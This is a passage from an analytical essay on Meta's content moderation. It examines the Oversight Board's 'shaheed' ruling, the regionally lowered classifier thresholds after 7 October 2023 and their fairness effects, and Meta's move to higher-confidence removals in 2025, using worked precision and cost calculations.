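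These invented figures show how the change could work. Suppose 10,000 posts call a listed person "shaheed" and 1,000 of them glorify violence. Suppose also that the new rule removes 70 per cent of the harmful posts and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Ban | Signals rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 1,000 | 700 |
| Harmless posts removed | 9,000 | 450 |
| Precision | 10% | 61% |

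The ban catches 300 more harmful posts but also removes 8,550 more harmless ones, so it is the better policy only if leaving up a harmful post is more than about 29 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

A minority of the Board would have accepted this tradeoff. Some members wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others urged caution because data was lacking on both the harm and the wrongful removals. The majority replied that no research had shown that the word causes violence, while the ban clearly damaged speech. Both sides were guessing how much harm missed posts would cause, as Anthropic had to with biology.

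According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024), the company tested the proposal on real posts from markets where the word is common. It concluded that the Board's three signals captured the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech too much, and it accepted the rule in full in July 2024. It gave no figures from the test. It also refused the Board's request to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language or region. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, criticised the response for vague wording and unclear thresholds.

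The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) contains the only published measurement of the effect. Daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent after the change. The Board compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts. The increase is consistent with the ban having suppressed many posts, but events in the war could also have changed how often people used the word. The figure excludes posts with 50,000 views or fewer and doesn't show how many of the additional posts were harmful.

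Meta has since adopted a similar rule for content about Antifa and the conspiracy theory movement QAnon. It announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove such content when it also contains signs of a threat.

None of the three views supports the original ban. A supporter of base rates would have labelled a sample of posts that called listed people "shaheed", used the result as a starting probability, and let the rest of each post raise or lower it. A supporter of content-only judgement would have asked what each post said about the person, which is close to what the Board recommended. A staged system would use the word to select posts for a closer reading. Software can also apply the Board's rule this way, by finding the word and then looking for the signals, and the word counts only in combination with other evidence from the same post.

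### Lower thresholds after 7 October

Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023), in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel. Meta normally hid a comment if its software was at least 80 per cent certain that the comment broke the rules. According to the newspaper's figures, which US senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a December 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta cut the threshold to 40 per cent across part of the Middle East, then to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories alone. Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta’s platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, lists the other places in the 40 per cent group as Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt.

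A comment that scored 30 per cent would therefore disappear if its author was in Ramallah but stay visible if the author was in Tel Aviv or Beirut. This violates individual fairness, and location is also a close proxy for nationality. Muslim employees at Meta objected in an internal forum, and one wrote that the company was contradicting its public statements. Meta had promised to apply its rules equally around the world.

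A Meta spokesperson said the figure was lower because more of the comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta wanted to match its results in other regions. It seems to have been trying to equalise how much abuse remained visible. Suppose one region produces 500 abusive comments a day and another produces 2,000. If the filter misses 40 per cent of the abuse in the first region, 200 abusive comments stay visible. To leave no more than 200 visible in the second, it can miss only 10 per cent, which will usually mean hiding more harmless comments too. Readers in both regions then see the same amount of abuse, but people in the second usually face a higher risk of having their harmless comments hidden.

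Meta's software had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, so its scores for that dialect were probably less reliable. Shtaya reports that Meta did not run its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data. The 40 per cent threshold may therefore have done little about abuse in Hebrew. The Intercept (2023) reported that Instagram had hidden a comment of three Palestinian flag emojis. Meta confirmed that it hid the flag in contexts it considered offensive.

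### What a surge can justify

A surge in harmful comments can raise the base rate, and calibrated scores should then rise too. If the operator keeps its threshold at 80 per cent, it will hide more comments, but each will still be at least 80 per cent likely to break the rules. Lowering the threshold on calibrated scores is different because the operator then hides comments on weaker evidence.

A threshold of 80 per cent makes sense if a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, and a threshold of 25 per cent makes sense if a miss is three times as bad as a false positive. By lowering its threshold from 80 to 25 per cent, Meta therefore multiplied the weight it gave to misses, relative to false positives, by 12. A larger number of harmful comments doesn't by itself make each one worse, so Meta would have needed another reason to give misses more weight, such as a greater danger that a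 hateful comment would lead to violence during a war.

A more favourable interpretation is that the lower threshold could have corrected for scores that were too low during the surge because they still reflected peacetime. The last column shows how much the odds of harm would have to rise for a comment at the new threshold to be 80 per cent likely to break the rules.

| Threshold | Cost of a miss, if a false positive costs 1 and the scores are accurate | Rise in the odds needed if the scores are out of date |
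|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | None |
| 40% | 1.5 | 6 times |
| 25% | 3 | 12 times |

If 2 per cent of comments broke the rules before the war, the rate would have to reach about 11 per cent to justify the 40 per cent threshold in this way, and about 20 per cent to justify the 25 per cent threshold.

Ynetnews reported a five- to tenfold increase in comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. If harmful and harmless comments both increased tenfold, the base rate would not have changed, and the scores would have needed no correction. If only harmful comments increased tenfold, the odds would have risen tenfold too, and Meta could have kept its 80 per cent standard by hiding comments with an old score above about 29 per cent. This calculation holds only if harmless comments looked the same as before the attacks. But many harmless comments contain violent language during a war,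 so such language is weaker evidence of abuse.

Meta could have settled the question by labelling a random sample of comments from each region, but it has not published results from any such sample. It also uses reviewers' decisions to retrain its classifiers. If retraining had already raised the scores in response to the surge, lowering the threshold would have adjusted for it twice.

A supporter of base rates would have recommended the sample and a matching correction in every region, with fresh samples as the surge faded. The content-only view would have required Meta to treat identical comments the same wherever the commenters lived. Meta could still have lowered the threshold for everyone if hateful comments had become more dangerous. A staged system would have sent comments with scores between 25 and 80 per cent to a second check by people or software that could read the dialect. This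 would have been the fairest option for commenters, but reviewers have the least time during a surge. Meta could have left most of these comments visible while they waited, hiding only those that seemed to threaten somebody.

### The Board's two wartime decisions

Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts. It told the Oversight Board that the change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages and covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta accepted more mistaken removals in order to catch more harmful content. This suggests that it was at least partly accepting weaker evidence, not only correcting outdated scores.

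The Oversight Board examined the policy in two decisions in December 2023. One, *Al-Shifa Hospital*, concerns an Instagram video of injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza. The caption condemned the attack. A classifier removed the video as too graphic, and Meta's software then rejected the user's appeal without human review. After the Board took the case, Meta restored the video with a warning screen.

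The Board said the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But Meta's software rejected the appeal because the classifier was highly confident, so the classifier might well have removed the video under the old threshold too. The case is stronger evidence against using the same classifier to decide an appeal than against lowering the threshold. A shortage of reviewers makes both missed violations and false positives more harmful, because nobody may catch them later.

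The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerns a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. The person who posted it wanted people to understand the horror of the attack. Meta removed the video because it matched one in a bank of banned material, so the threshold did not affect the removal. The company's rules banned footage of the moment of an attack on visible victims, even in posts that condemned the attack.

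The Board thought this strict rule was justified at first, when Hamas was broadcasting videos of hostages and people feared it would show executions. But the rule soon became harder to justify, because hostages' families began sharing the same footage to draw attention to their relatives. Meta made an exception for certain accounts around 20 October and for everyone on 16 November, which the Board considered too late.

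In both cases the Board accepted that a crisis can require temporary restrictions, but not that safety justified removing graphic posts that raised awareness of possible war crimes. Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds by 11 December 2023, more than nine weeks after the attack.

To limit the damage from mistakes, Meta withheld strikes when it removed videos that matched its banks. This reduces the harm of a wrongful removal, so it can justify a somewhat lower threshold. If strikes accounted for half of that harm, withholding them would lower an 80 per cent threshold to about 67 per cent. Lowering it to 40 per cent would require strikes to account for five-sixths of the harm. The Board considered the measure helpful but insufficient, since the user still can't share the information.

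Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries in which it concluded that Meta had wrongly restricted content on Palestine. It identified six kinds of restriction, including removed posts, suspended accounts and reduced visibility, and found at least 100 instances of each. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal system malfunctioned.

Human Rights Watch says its cases are not necessarily representative. They show that these failures happened many times and in many countries, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without the total number of posts. They also can't show how many of the mistakes came from the lower thresholds, or whether posts supporting Israel fared better.

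### Requiring more confidence from 2025

In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing content, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta’s Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. The filters would look only for illegal content and serious violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this was a trade-off.

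According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one to two of every ten removals the company made in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta then raised its thresholds, switched off systems that made too many errors, and in some cases required several layers of review. Mistakes in the United States halved within three months, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a total reduction of more than 75 per cent.

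Some of this drop may reflect fewer removals. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. If a company halves both its removals and its mistakes, its precision stays the same. Meta's precision figures for 2026 are only slightly above the top of the range it gave for December 2024.

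The effect on harmful content is harder to measure. Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds hardly changed in the first quarter, though bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose more and has since roughly tripled.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
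| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

If Meta's explanations are right, higher thresholds account for only part of the increase, and no outsider can calculate how much. Meta changed both its rules and its thresholds in January 2025, and a post that no longer breaks a rule no longer counts as harmful. SMEX therefore doubts that the first-quarter figures reflect what users see.

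A better classifier can avoid some of this trade-off. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity that its other systems had missed, and the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Overall precision stayed about the same as the year before. But Meta's precision figures are global averages, so they do not show whether Meta is less likely to act against harmless comments in Palestinian Arabic now than it was in October 2023.
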